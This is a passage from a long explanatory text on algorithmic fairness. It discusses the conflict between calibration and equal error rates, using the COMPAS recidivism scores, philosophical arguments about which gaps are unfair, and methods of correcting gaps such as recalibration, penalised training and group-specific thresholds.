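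Elzayn and Goldin tested the equation by training their own models on the COMPAS data. They used four types of model, from logistic regression to gradient boosting, varied the number of inputs, and recalibrated each model overall. More inputs made the models more accurate, and the total fell, as the equation predicts. They then tried correction methods from two widely used fairness toolkits. Methods that reduced one kind of gap tended to increase another, and usually increased the total too. In a logistic regression with a penalty for error imbalance among positives, strengthening the penalty reduced that imbalance but increased miscalibration by more.

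One limit of the equation, which they state, is that large gaps in opposite directions can cancel out, because its terms can be positive or negative. For example, take two groups of equal size, E and F, that both have a base rate of 50%. The model gives everyone in group E a score of 0.5. In group F it gives half the people 0.1 and half 0.9, and all the scores are accurate. The budget is zero because the base rates are equal. But positives average 0.5 in E and 0.82 in F, while negatives average 0.5 in E and 0.18 in F. The differences of −0.32 and +0.32 add up to zero, although the model is far more useful for group F.

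The equation also takes this simple form only when the outcome is yes or no. When outcomes are amounts, the conditions can sometimes all hold, as Elzayn and Goldin show with an example. Suppose that repair bills are spread evenly between £0 and £1,000. A model can tell only whether a bill will be in the upper or lower half, so it predicts £750 or £250. One group makes up 90% of the people with bills in the upper half and 10% of those in the lower half, so its average bill is £700 and the other group's is £300. The predictions are imprecise and the groups differ, but people with the same prediction have the same average bill in both groups, and people with the same bill get the same prediction.

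The equation applies to two groups at a time and requires a score that is calibrated overall. The score may no longer be calibrated when the model is used on a new population.

### How tightly the conflict binds in practice

The theorems by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues are mainly about exact equality, which few practitioners need. In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2022), Bell, Bynum and colleagues allowed small gaps of, say, 2, 5 or 10 percentage points. They derived a formula that takes the two groups' base rates and the largest acceptable gaps, and returns the combinations of error rates that satisfy all the limits. With small tolerances and moderately different base rates, many combinations keep each group's FPR, FNR and PPV close to the other group's. Experiments on five real datasets supported this.

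Limited capacity makes it even easier. In the two-group example, suppose the model could flag only 100 of the 400 people with a score of 0.8, chosen at random. On average, it would flag 75 in group A and 25 in group B.

| 100 flags | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 2.6% | 0.7% | 2.0 points |
| FNR | 86.0% | 92.3% | 6.3 points |
| PPV | 80% | 80% | 0 |

This model falls within a tolerance of 7 points, but a truly negative person in group A is still nearly four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B, the same ratio as before. The gap in points shrank because the model flags so few people, so a reviewer who sets tolerances in percentage points should look at the ratios too. The formula gives the combinations that are arithmetically possible, but whether any model can reach them depends on how well the available data predict the outcome.

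The gaps in the COMPAS data were larger than the arithmetic required. If each group had kept its own PPV but both had the white defendants' FNR of 47.7%, the identity would give FPRs of 32.6% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants, a gap of 9 points instead of 21. The rest of the gap arose because the journalists applied one cut-off to two groups with different score distributions.

Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, explains why this happens so regularly. In the two-group example, 30% of group A and 60% of group B have a score of 0.1, so the ratio of A's share to B's is 0.5. The ratio is 1.33 at a score of 0.4 and 3 at 0.8. When this ratio only ever rises with the score, the two distributions have a monotone likelihood ratio. Camp proved that if this holds, a given score means the same risk in both groups, and a higher score means a higher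 risk, then the group with the higher base rate will have a larger share of its members flagged, a higher FPR and a lower FNR at every threshold that flags some people but not everyone. No single threshold can therefore close the gap.

Camp also proved a minimum size for the gaps. Either the ratio of the FNRs is at least as large as the ratio of the base rates, or the ratio of the FPRs is at least as large as the ratio of the groups' shares of negatives. In the COMPAS data both are true. The ratio is 1.70 for the FNRs and 1.31 for the base rates, and it is 1.91 for the FPRs and 1.25 for the shares of negatives.

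The condition is easy to check because it depends on the distribution of the model's scores, not on people's true risks, which are unknown. Camp found that the COMPAS scores meet it, and cites evidence that models of loan repayment, police searches and law school admissions do too. He concludes that error rates measure unfairness poorly or not at all when the groups' risks are expected to differ. He also warns against using his result to excuse a model from other checks or to decide how large a gap is normal.

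Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) proved in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite list of tests can certify that a model treats two groups alike. Many fairness criteria compare the average of some quantity in the two groups. The equal selection rates criterion, for instance, compares the average of a quantity that is 1 for people the model flags and 0 for everyone else. Each criterion covers one way the groups can differ, and there are infinitely many. A model that flags equal shares at a threshold of 0.5 might flag very unequal shares at 0.25. So if the groups' data differ at all, a model that passes every test on a list will fail some test that isn't on it, even when the base rates are equal.

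This objection to fairness testing is weaker than it may sound. The test that the model fails can be any quantity whose average differs between the groups, including one that matters to nobody. A good list of tests still helps, because the largest difference that could go undetected shrinks as the list grows.

The same paper strengthens the older results. When base rates differ, a score that is informative but imperfect can't have even two of these three properties:

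- The same distribution in both groups, which gives equal selection rates at every threshold.
- The same distribution among people with the same outcome, which gives equal error rates at every threshold.
- The same meaning in both groups, so that people with equal scores have equal risks.

Approximate versions are compatible. Matsui Smola and Smola calculated how much predictive power a model must give up as its inputs reveal less about group membership, and the loss is greater when the groups' base rates are further apart.

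### Why people far from the threshold affect error rates

Error rates are averages over whole groups, including people who would get the same decision under any sensible threshold. Suppose the outcome in the two-group example is reoffending, and the police begin arresting many more people in group A for minor offences. This adds 500 people with a score of 0.1, of whom 450 are negative and 50 positive. The model flags none of them. Group A's FPR falls from 10.5% to 5.9%, because the same 60 false positives are now divided by 1,020 negatives instead of 570. With about 1,830 extra arrests instead of 500, it would fall to 2.7%, the same as group B's. The gap would have closed because the police had treated group A worse, and the 60 people wrongly flagged would be no better off.

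Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this the problem of infra-marginality. The marginal people are those close to the threshold, whose treatment would change if it moved slightly. The FPR and FNR also depend on everyone else, so they vary with the shape of each group's risk distribution. If one group has more people at high risk, a model that estimates everyone's risk correctly and applies one threshold to all of them will produce unequal error rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel regard such a rule as a good starting point for fair decisions because it treats equally risky people alike.

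PPV has the same weakness. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) describes imaginary police officers who search red drivers when the chance of finding something illegal is at least 30%, and blue drivers when it is at least 25%. Suppose all the red drivers they search have a 35% chance of carrying something, while half of the blue drivers have a 25% chance and half have a 65% chance. Searches then succeed 35% of the time for red drivers and 45% of the time for blue drivers. Comparing these averages suggests that the officers discriminate against red drivers, although they actually search blue drivers on weaker evidence.

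A better comparison is between people near the threshold in each group. In the two-group example, the lowest score that leads to a flag is 0.8, and 80% of people with that score are positive in both groups, so the model applies the same standard of evidence to each. With real scores, this comparison needs many people close to the threshold in both groups, and small groups may not have enough.

### Telling a difference in base rates from worse prediction

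An unequal error rate can also be a sign that the model predicts badly for one group. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model usually performs differently on groups whose data differ, so the gap alone doesn't prove this. A reviewer has to check calibration and ranking within each group.

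A comparison between groups should start with whether the score is calibrated for each. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, and men with the same score more than 60%. A woman with a 7 was about as risky as a man with a 5, and the difference was similar across the range of scores. This is a fault in the score, because a judge who relied on it would detain some women who were less risky than some of the men released. Adding gender to the model would fix it. Northpointe sells a version for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

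The same check gives a different result by race. Chouldechova found the scores approximately calibrated for Black and white defendants. Where they were off, they were slightly too low for Black defendants, who had higher rearrest rates than white defendants in every risk category. COMPAS also ranked defendants about equally well in both groups. ProPublica measured how often the person who reoffended sooner had the higher score, and got 62.3% for Black defendants and 62.5% for white defendants. This suggests that error rates differ by race mainly because the two groups' scores are distributed differently, not because COMPAS predicts worse for one group. Its predictions are fairly poor for both groups, since guessing would give 50%.

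Pfohl and colleagues also suggest reweighting one group to resemble the other and then recalculating the error rates. In the two-group example, a reviewer can count each person in group B as 0.5 of a person at a score of 0.1, 1.33 at 0.4 and 3 at 0.8, which gives group B the same mix of scores as group A. Group B's FPR becomes 10.5% and its FNR 44.2%, the same as group A's, so the whole gap came from the mix. If a gap had remained, the same score would have meant different risks in the two groups. Matching on scores therefore checks calibration, but it also shows how many points of the gap come from each cause.

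A score can pass the calibration check and still ignore information that matters for one group. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood, leaving out income and credit history. If Black and white applicants default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, but the bank will refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in risky areas.

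In the two-group example, suppose that the outcome is an illness and the model lacks a test result that would separate low-risk from medium-risk people in group B. It gives all 900 of them a score of 0.2, which is their average risk, so the scores remain calibrated. At the threshold of 0.25 from the previous section, the results are:

| | Group A | Group B, with the test result | Group B, without it |
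|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| FPR | 52.6% | 27.0% | 2.7% |
| FNR | 7.0% | 23.1% | 69.2% |

Without the test result, the model misses 180 of the 260 ill people in group B instead of 60. Calibration doesn't reveal this, but the drop in AUC does.

A small difference in AUC between groups is weaker evidence of an error. Groups A and B have AUCs of 0.80 and 0.78 even though every score is accurate, because AUC also depends on how widely risks vary within a group. It is harder to rank people who are all at similar risk. A reviewer who finds a lower AUC for one group can test whether it is avoidable by training a model on that group alone, or by adding inputs that might matter more for it. If the AUC rises, the original model could have predicted better for that group. If nothing helps, the group may be harder to predict with the existing data,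 and finding out would require better data.

These checks all depend on the records. Pfohl and colleagues show that when people's chances of appearing in the data depend on both the outcome and their group, a model can be calibrated for every group in the data but not in the population. The COMPAS checks compare scores with arrests, so they would miss any difference between the groups in how often an offence leads to an arrest.

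## Deciding whether a gap between groups is unfair

Even when a model's scores are accurate for both groups and the gap in error rates comes from their different base rates, people can disagree about whether the gap is unfair to anyone. Philosophers and lawyers have debated this mainly in response to the COMPAS dispute, often using small invented cases. Some hold that fairness requires equal error rates, the measure behind ProPublica's criticism, and others that it requires calibration within groups, which is closer to Northpointe's defence.

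### The case against requiring equal error rates

The philosopher Robert Long argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. In his view, a fair procedure weighs the harm of wrongly flagging people against the harm of failing to flag those who should be flagged, and then uses the same threshold for everyone for whom those harms are similar. When base rates differ, a shared threshold produces unequal rates as a by-product, and removing the gap would require different thresholds. In the two-group example at a threshold of 0.5, raising group B's false positive rate from 2.7% to group A's 10.5% would mean flagging about 96 of the 300 people in group B who scored 0.4, and nobody in group A with the same score.

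Long gives the example of a teacher who marks papers from two sections of a course. Each paper deserves an A or a B, and in both sections 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are correct.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given wrongly | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers that got a B | 10% | 40% |

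Filbert, a student in Section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as he would have been in Section 1. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the teacher would have marked his paper the same way there. So Filbert can complain about the mistake, but not that the teacher was unfair to his section. More generally, if a gap gives nobody a reason to prefer being in the other group, nobody can complain that it makes the procedure unfair.

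Comparing FPRs can even make the wrong group look worse off. If the teacher marked Section 1 more harshly and gave it 12 Bs, 3 of them wrongly, 15% of the A papers there would get a B. That is still much lower than the 40% in Section 2, but Filbert would now be better off where he is.

The argument assumes that the teacher marked every paper the same way, which the numbers don't establish. If the teacher misjudged one A paper in ten in each section, Section 2 would have one wrong B, not four. Its A papers may have been harder to tell from B papers, or the teacher may have expected weaker work there and marked accordingly. If expectations did affect the marking, Filbert would have a good reason to prefer Section 1. A reviewer therefore needs to check whether the same case would get the same score in either group.

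Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) uses coins to make a broader argument. Each person gets a random coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, then goes to one of two rooms at random. An algorithm uses the labelled chance as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. The room plays no part in the prediction, and no other method could be expected to predict better. In Room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In Room B, 10 have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4.

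| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| FPR | 30% | 40% |
| FNR | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |

Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria, including equal error rates and equal selection rates. The coin predictions violate all of them except calibration within groups, even though the base rates are equal. Since the predictions are clearly fair, he concludes that none of the other ten criteria is necessary for fairness. The example leaves calibration as a possible requirement but doesn't prove that it is one. He argues for calibration because without it, the same score would be evidence of a different risk depending on a person's group.

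One objection is that a prediction about a coin harms nobody. Hedden answers that we could attach prizes and penalties to the predictions, and the algorithm would still not treat anyone differently because of their room. He also accepts that rooms are unlike races or genders, which have histories of oppression and affect how people live. But a single counterexample refutes the claim that a criterion is always necessary for fairness.

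*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply by Hertweck, Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. They argue that predicting how a person's coin will land from that coin's own label is morally different from predicting whether someone will reoffend or default from data about similar people. They conclude that a criterion that doesn't matter for coins may still matter for people.

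This reply limits Hedden's conclusion without overturning it. The coin case doesn't show that equal error rates never matter in a court, but it would take a further argument to show that they do. The coin case also leaves out a common source of unfairness. The coins' labels contain everything anyone could know, whereas developers choose which information a real model uses, and that information may work better for one group. The bank that scored applicants only by neighbourhood, for example, had calibrated scores but was still unfair to creditworthy people in risky areas.

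### Whether fairness requires calibration

Long thinks a single threshold treats people equally only if the score is calibrated. Suppose a score of 8 meant an 80% risk of rearrest for white defendants and 60% for Black defendants, and a judge who didn't know this detained everyone with an 8. A Black defendant with that score would have a 40% chance of being detained needlessly, and a white defendant 20%. The judge would in effect be using a lower threshold for Black defendants.

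Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a political scientist at Aarhus University, disagrees that calibration is always required. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, he imagines 500 men and 500 women applying for a job. Past discrimination has kept most of the women from getting the necessary experience, so 180 men and only 20 women are qualified. The hiring committee ignores gender and correctly judges 90% of qualified applicants and 90% of unqualified ones.

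| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Judged qualified | 194 | 66 |
| Of whom really qualified | 162 (84%) | 18 (27%) |
| FPR | 10% | 10% |
| FNR | 10% | 10% |

The committee's judgements are not calibrated, because a man it considers qualified is three times as likely to actually be qualified as a woman it considers qualified. But most people wouldn't say the committee is biased against men. Researchers often test for bias by sending employers identical applications under male and female names, and the committee would pass that test. To make its judgements calibrated, it would have to treat men and women differently.

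Lippert-Rasmussen argues that sentencing is no different from hiring in this respect, so calibration isn't necessary there either. He doesn't think it matters whether a computer or a committee decides. If both reached the same decision about every applicant, nobody could complain about bias in one but not the other. He also uses Long's argument about Filbert to argue against requiring calibration. An unqualified man has a 10% chance of being judged qualified and would have the same chance if he were a woman, so he has no reason to prefer being a woman and no complaint about the missing calibration.

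He concludes that adjusting scores to equalise error rates could be fair in principle, even if the scores were then no longer calibrated. He doesn't recommend that judges do this, because preventing crime and keeping the courts legitimate also matter.

The hiring example is good evidence that calibration isn't always necessary, but it is weaker evidence for adjusting scores, because the committee adjusts nothing and gets equal error rates by ignoring gender. COMPAS doesn't use race either, but equalising its error rates would mean treating defendants with the same record differently because of their race. Ignoring group membership leads to equal error rates if mistakes depend only on whether a person is qualified. It leads to calibration if the score uses all the recorded facts accurately and people with the same facts are equally risky in both groups.

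Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that whether a gap between groups is unfair depends on how people use the score. They define unfairness as wrongful discrimination, which usually means that a practice leaves one group worse off than another. In one of their examples, a service estimates how likely users are to enjoy a film, and Ann and Bob watch a film if the estimate is above 50%. Watching a film they enjoy is worth +1, watching one they dislike −1, and not watching 0. If the estimates are accurate for women but not for men, Bob will watch some films he probably won't like and skip some he probably would, so men will be worse off.

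Equal error rates wouldn't solve this. Suppose the service wrongly recommends the same number of films to men and to women, but the men have a 10% chance of enjoying theirs and the women a 40% chance. Each wrong recommendation then leaves a man worse off by 0.8 on average and a woman by 0.2.

In Loi and Heitz's other example, a judge deciding on parole uses different risk thresholds for men and women to equalise the error rates. The resulting "high risk" and "low risk" labels aren't calibrated. They count one unit of harm for each person the judge keeps in prison who would not have reoffended, and no harm otherwise. Men and women who would not have reoffended then suffer the same average harm, so neither group is worse off.

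The film example is convincing because bad scores harm the same people who rely on them. The parole example depends on how one counts harm. If the judge wrongly imprisoned 10% of the people in each group who would not reoffend, that would be 57 of every 1,000 people in group A and 74 of every 1,000 in group B, because a larger share of B would not reoffend. The average harm per person would therefore be higher in B. Loi and Heitz acknowledge this and show that the judge could equalise that average instead, again without calibration. But their count leaves out victims of crime, and the judge would treat equally risky men and women differently.

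Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a possible compromise in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*. Their condition, called spanning, is weaker than calibration, and a score can meet it while also having equal error rates across groups. This won't satisfy Long or Hedden, because the same score could still mean different risks in different groups.

### What unequal errors can reveal

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), law professor Deborah Hellman connects calibration and PPV with what we should believe about a person, and error rates with what we should do. Suppose a juror is 75% sure that John punched Bill. She should vote to acquit John in a criminal trial and to hold him liable in a civil one. Her belief is the same in both, but convicting an innocent person is a much worse mistake than making him pay damages.

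Hellman imagines a medical test for two groups, the Greens and the Blues. About three-quarters of positive results are correct in both groups. But the test misses 9% of sick Greens and 58% of sick Blues, and it gives false positives to 59% of healthy Greens and 8% of healthy Blues. Most of the sick people it misses are Blues, and most of the healthy people it wrongly flags are Greens.

She therefore compares the ratio of the FPR to the FNR, which is about 6.5 for the Greens and 0.14 for the Blues. A large difference might mean an institution is more willing to risk one kind of mistake with one group than another, but it doesn't have to. In the two-group example, the ratio is 0.24 for group A and 0.04 for group B, although the threshold is the same for everyone.

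Hellman treats unequal ratios as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the model is adding to an earlier injustice, not as unfair in themselves. Hedden's coin example doesn't refute this, because a warning sign can sometimes be wrong. Hellman also argues that better accuracy would reduce the problem, and that developers should sometimes use race to achieve it. For example, unstable housing may predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black defendants.

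### Whether the flag is a burden or a benefit

Which group a gap in error rates harms depends on what the flag is used for. The table shows two possible uses of the model in the two-group example, at a threshold of 0.5.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud: honest people investigated | 60 of 570 (10.5%) | 20 of 740 (2.7%) |
| Illness: sick people treated | 240 of 430 (55.8%) | 80 of 260 (30.8%) |

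Honest people in group A have more to complain about if a flag leads to an investigation, but sick people in group B do if it leads to treatment. Long makes the same point by imagining that officials gave money to defendants with high COMPAS scores instead of detaining them. Equalising the false positive rate would then mean a higher threshold for Black defendants, so fewer of them would get the money.

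A reviewer should start with the error that harms the people being scored, such as a false positive that sends an innocent person to prison or a false negative that leaves a patient untreated. Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that harm and benefit are morally different here, because we could also describe staying out of prison as a benefit. He is right that the label doesn't matter, but changing it doesn't change who loses from each error.

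Focusing on the gap can also lead to a worse decision. In the illness version, lowering the threshold to 0.25 reduces the number of missed patients from 190 to 30 in group A and from 180 to 60 in group B. But the ratio of group B's FNR to group A's rises from 1.6 to 3.3. Someone who only wanted to keep that ratio small would choose the higher threshold and miss 280 more sick people.

### Where the difference in base rates comes from

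A group may have a higher base rate of crime or a lower rate of qualification because of past injustice. In Lippert-Rasmussen's hiring example, so few women are qualified because of discrimination. If the committee raised its standard for women to make its judgements calibrated, qualified women would lose out a second time. But Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that adding to an earlier injustice is wrong in itself.

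Hedden thinks the unfairness in such cases may lie in society or in how people use a score, even if the score is fair. He compares this to a charge for driving into a city at busy times, which takes a larger share of poor people's income. He thinks a government would do better to cut poor drivers' income tax than to exempt them from the charge. Similarly, an institution could leave a risk score alone and change the thresholds it uses, or governments could reform policing. He recognises that this is often unrealistic, since a company that sells risk scores can't reform policing. Changing the score may then be the best option left, even though the score wasn't unfair.

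Long would allow different thresholds if mistakes do more harm to one group. He thinks detention before trial may be worse for Black defendants and their communities. A high false positive rate can also make each further mistake worse, because a community suffers more when many of its innocent members are in jail. In the two-group example, the cost formula implies that people in group A who scored 0.8 should escape the flag only if a false positive there is more than four times as bad as a false negative. This argument depends on the harm, not on the base rate, so people can check it against evidence about what detention does to families and neighbourhoods.

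### Whether people can avoid the flag

Unequal error rates seem worse if people can do little to avoid a flag. In the fraud version of the example, the model flags 55.8% of fraudsters and 10.5% of honest people in group A, a difference of 45 percentage points. In group B it flags 30.8% and 2.7%, a difference of 28 points. Being honest therefore seems to reduce a person's chance of investigation more in group A than in group B, although honest people in group A still face a higher risk.

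This gives people an incentive to be honest only if honest behaviour changes their score. If the model uses only age and postcode, a person who gives up fraud keeps the same score, and the 45 points only reflect other ways in which fraudsters and honest people tend to differ. A model that uses recent, accurate tax records gives people more control over their score.

Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, use a mathematical model to study what happens when people respond to how an institution classifies them. Following a rule costs each person something, and a favourable decision is worth *r* to them. *T* is the chance that someone who follows the rule gets a favourable decision, and *F* is the chance for someone who doesn't. A person follows the rule if

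cost of following the rule ≤ r × (T − F)

With equal error rates, *T* and *F* are the same for both groups, so people with the same costs have the same incentive as long as *r* is also the same. An institution can change a group's base rate, the share who follow the rule, by changing *r*. The impossibility theorems only apply when base rates differ, so the institution can avoid them by first equalising the error rates and then choosing rewards that make the base rates equal.

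In one example, the average cost of following the rule is 0 in group X and 1 in group Y. Without any reward, 50% of X and 16% of Y follow it. If *T* − *F* is 0.5, a reward worth 2 for group Y and 0 for group X raises Y to 50% as well. Both groups then have the same error rates and PPV, but the same decision has different consequences for each group.

Sometimes the same reward works for both groups. In another example, costs vary more in X than in Y, and one sufficiently large reward brings compliance to 84% in both groups. In a third, the only equal stakes that work penalise people for following the rule, and compliance falls to 16% in both groups, which is a form of levelling down.

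Penn and Patty neither measure how real people respond nor recommend a particular policy. Their model suits tax compliance or benefit claims, where people can still decide what to do, but not past crimes or medical diagnoses. It could therefore apply to the fraud version of the two-group example but not to the illness version.

### Where the positions agree and disagree

Long, Hedden, Hellman and Lippert-Rasmussen agree that unequal error rates don't prove a model is unfair but can be a reason to investigate it. Long and Hedden, the strongest supporters of calibration among the four, also accept that a calibrated score can be part of an unfair decision. Much of a reviewer's remaining work is therefore uncontroversial, since it consists of finding out how the errors arise, whom they hurt and how badly.

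Long and Hedden disagree with Lippert-Rasmussen about whether fairness requires calibration. By Long's and Hedden's standards, COMPAS is unfair to the women whose risk it overstates. Lippert-Rasmussen suggests that a lack of calibration in sentencing isn't unfair if it reflects different base rates, as it seems to here. That is hard to accept, because a judge who relies on the score would detain some women who are less dangerous than men who go free. His hiring example shows that calibration isn't always necessary for fairness, but this case suggests that it sometimes is.

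They also disagree about whether it can be fair to treat equally risky people differently to make error rates more equal between groups. Long thinks unequal error rates alone never justify it, while Lippert-Rasmussen and Loi and Heitz think it can be fair in some cases. The answer partly depends on whose point of view counts. A judge can't tell who is innocent and can only give the same treatment to people with the same evidence. An innocent defendant in group A may object that the court detains innocent people in her group nearly four times as often as innocent people in group B.

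## Correcting a gap, and what each correction costs

People who decide to reduce a gap between groups can do it in several ways. Some reduce errors for one group without making decisions worse for the other. Others close the gap by making decisions worse for somebody, so it makes sense to try them last. The illness version of the two-group example, in which a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, lets us compare the harm from errors under each method. At a threshold of 0.25, the model wrongly flags 52.6% of healthy people in group A and 27.0% in group B, and its errors do as much harm as 770 false alarms.

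### Better information about the badly predicted group

The best correction is usually to improve predictions for the group the model serves worse, by collecting more cases from that group or adding inputs that matter for it. In the earlier case where the model lacked a test result for group B, adding the result cuts B's miss rate from 69.2% to 23.1% and the cost of errors from 950 to 770, and nothing changes for group A.

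Removing information tends to have the opposite effect, even when developers do it to make a model fairer. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, used an American survey with more than 1,800 features to predict who would be able to pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. They simulated a cautious lender that approves only people with about a 90% chance of paying.

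| | Creditworthy people approved, more education | Creditworthy people approved, less education | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 79.5% | 66.1% | 0.517 |
| Sensitive features left out | 60.3% | 51.8% | 0.591 |

Leaving out the sensitive features narrowed the gap from 13 points to 9, but only because the lender turned down more creditworthy people in both groups.

Better information is the right correction when a group has a noticeably lower AUC with a plausible cause, such as a small sample or a missing input. It isn't possible when the useful data don't exist, and it can't remove the part of a gap that comes from base rates. Even with the test result, the model misses ill people in group B more than three times as often as in group A.

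### Choosing among equally accurate models

Developers usually train many models before they pick one, and several often perform about equally well, which is called model multiplicity. Two models might each make 500 false positives and 90 misses, but one might have 60 of its misses in group B and the other only 45. Choosing the second reduces the misses in group B without increasing either total. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black and colleagues argue that alternatives like the second model almost always exist, and that the companies that build and use models should be responsible for looking for them.

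The search takes little effort, but it can favour a model that did well by luck. In samples the size of groups A and B, the measured gap in miss rates has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If a developer tested 20 models with the same true gap on separate samples, the best of them would look about 5 points better than it was. The developer should therefore measure the chosen model's gap again on cases not used to choose it. Models should also count as "equally accurate" only if their errors do the same total harm at the threshold people will use, because two models with the same overall accuracy can make very different numbers of misses.

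### Recalibrating each group separately

If the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups, the developer can fit a separate correction for each group. Benger and Ligett did this in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) for a model predicting whether Californians' incomes exceeded a set amount. They sorted each sex's scores into 100 bands and replaced each score with the share of people in that band whose incomes exceeded the amount. To fit the correction, they used predictions for people the model had not trained on.

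Recalibration improves decisions, but it can widen the gap in error rates. In the earlier case, a score of 0.4 meant a 55% risk in group A and a 20% risk in group B, and a threshold of 0.25 flagged everyone with that score. After recalibration, the 300 people in B have a score of 0.2, so the model no longer flags them. This lowers the cost of errors by 60, but it widens the gap in false positive rates from 15 points to 45 and the gap in miss rates from 24 points to 54. Someone who wants equal error rates would consider this worse, although each person in B now gets the better decision for their risk.

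The method needs enough cases in every group. It also relies on the records, so it would make the scores worse in the benefit fraud example.

### Changing how the model learns

Developers can also reduce a gap during training. Reweighting gives some cases more influence than others, as Amsterdam did with its welfare-screening model, discussed later. Penalised training adds the gap to the quantity that training minimises:

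prediction errors + penalty weight × gap between groups

Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, used penalized regression to predict kidney failure among 67,901 high-risk American patients. An ordinary model identified 38% of the patients whose kidneys failed the next year. That share was 6 percentage points lower for Black patients than for white patients, 8 points lower for Hispanic non-white patients and 15 points lower for Asian patients.

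Their penalty works through case weights. In training, patients whose kidneys later failed get a weight above 1 if they are from a penalised group and below 1 if they are white. Everyone else gets a weight of 1. For example, a penalty weight of 0.01 for Black patients alone would give weights of about 1.14 for Black patients whose kidneys failed and 0.96 for white patients whose kidneys failed. Race affects the weights but isn't an input, so the finished model can make predictions without a patient's race.

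The best version closed the gaps for Black and Hispanic patients, cut the average gap by 85%, and lost less than a point of accuracy. It also caught slightly more patients overall (39%). But Asian patients still had a 10-point gap. They made up 2% of the sample, and only about 100 of them had kidney failure, so their errors had little influence on the total. Other settings reduced their gap to between 2 and 4 points, but the model then caught only 27% to 32% of all patients.

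Penalised training suits groups that are large enough to learn from, and it works best when the ordinary model fits them poorly. The effect of a given penalty is hard to predict, so developers have to try many. Penalties can also distort the model's scores. According to *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017), even logistic regression can lose its calibration when trained under such constraints, just as it does when developers rebalance the data.

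### Different thresholds for different groups

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, showed how to equalise error rates without retraining the model. Their method needs each person's score and group, and past data on outcomes. The developer works out which combinations of false positive rate and miss rate are possible for each group with these scores. From the combinations possible for every group, the developer then chooses the one with the lowest expected loss.

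Separate thresholds are enough to equalise one of the rates when scores are fine-grained. Equalising both usually also requires randomly flagging only some of the people with a certain score. The two-group example has only three scores, so equalising even one rate requires this random selection. The counts in the table are averages over the random selection, rounded to whole people.

| Rule | FPR in A | FPR in B | FNR in A | FNR in B | False positives | Misses | Cost |
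|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, 0.25 | 52.6% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 23.1% | 500 | 90 | 770 |
| Lower A's FPR to B's | 27.0% | 27.0% | 29.6% | 23.1% | 354 | 187 | 916 |
| Raise B's FPR to A's | 52.6% | 52.6% | 7.0% | 15.0% | 689 | 69 | 896 |
| Equal FNR, cheapest way | 34.4% | 27.0% | 23.1% | 23.1% | 396 | 159 | 874 |
| Equal FPR and FNR, cheapest way | 38.5% | 38.5% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 505 | 134 | 907 |

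To lower group A's false positive rate to B's, the model would flag only about 39% of the people in A who scored 0.4. This spares 146 healthy people a false alarm but misses 97 more ill people in A. A's miss rate rises from 7.0% to 29.6%, going from below B's to above it. Raising B's false positive rate to A's instead means flagging about 35% of the people in B who scored 0.1, which flags about 190 more healthy people and only 21 more ill people.

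The rule that equalises both rates is also hard to defend to individuals. It leaves 134 people in group A unflagged although they have a 40% risk of illness, and it flags 95 people in group B whose risk is 10%.

Hardt and colleagues give two good arguments for their criterion. First, a perfect model always satisfies it, whereas a rule requiring equal selection rates would rule out a perfect model in the illness example, because 43% of A and 26% of B are ill. Second, their method shifts the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker, who then has a reason to collect better data. The second argument works for a lender, who loses money when its predictions are poor, but it is weaker in the illness example, where patients bear most of the burden.

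Separate thresholds treat equally risky people differently because of their group, which anti-discrimination law sometimes forbids, as the next section explains. Randomising raises the further objection that chance decides what happens to some people. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) proposes gathering more information about some people instead, and finds that this outperforms randomisation.

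Pleiss and colleagues tried to equalise errors between groups while keeping the scores calibrated. When base rates differ, the impossibility theorem rules out equal average scores across groups for both positives and negatives, so they equalised only one of the two. They proved that the best way to do this is to withhold information by replacing the scores of randomly chosen people in the better-predicted group with that group's base rate.

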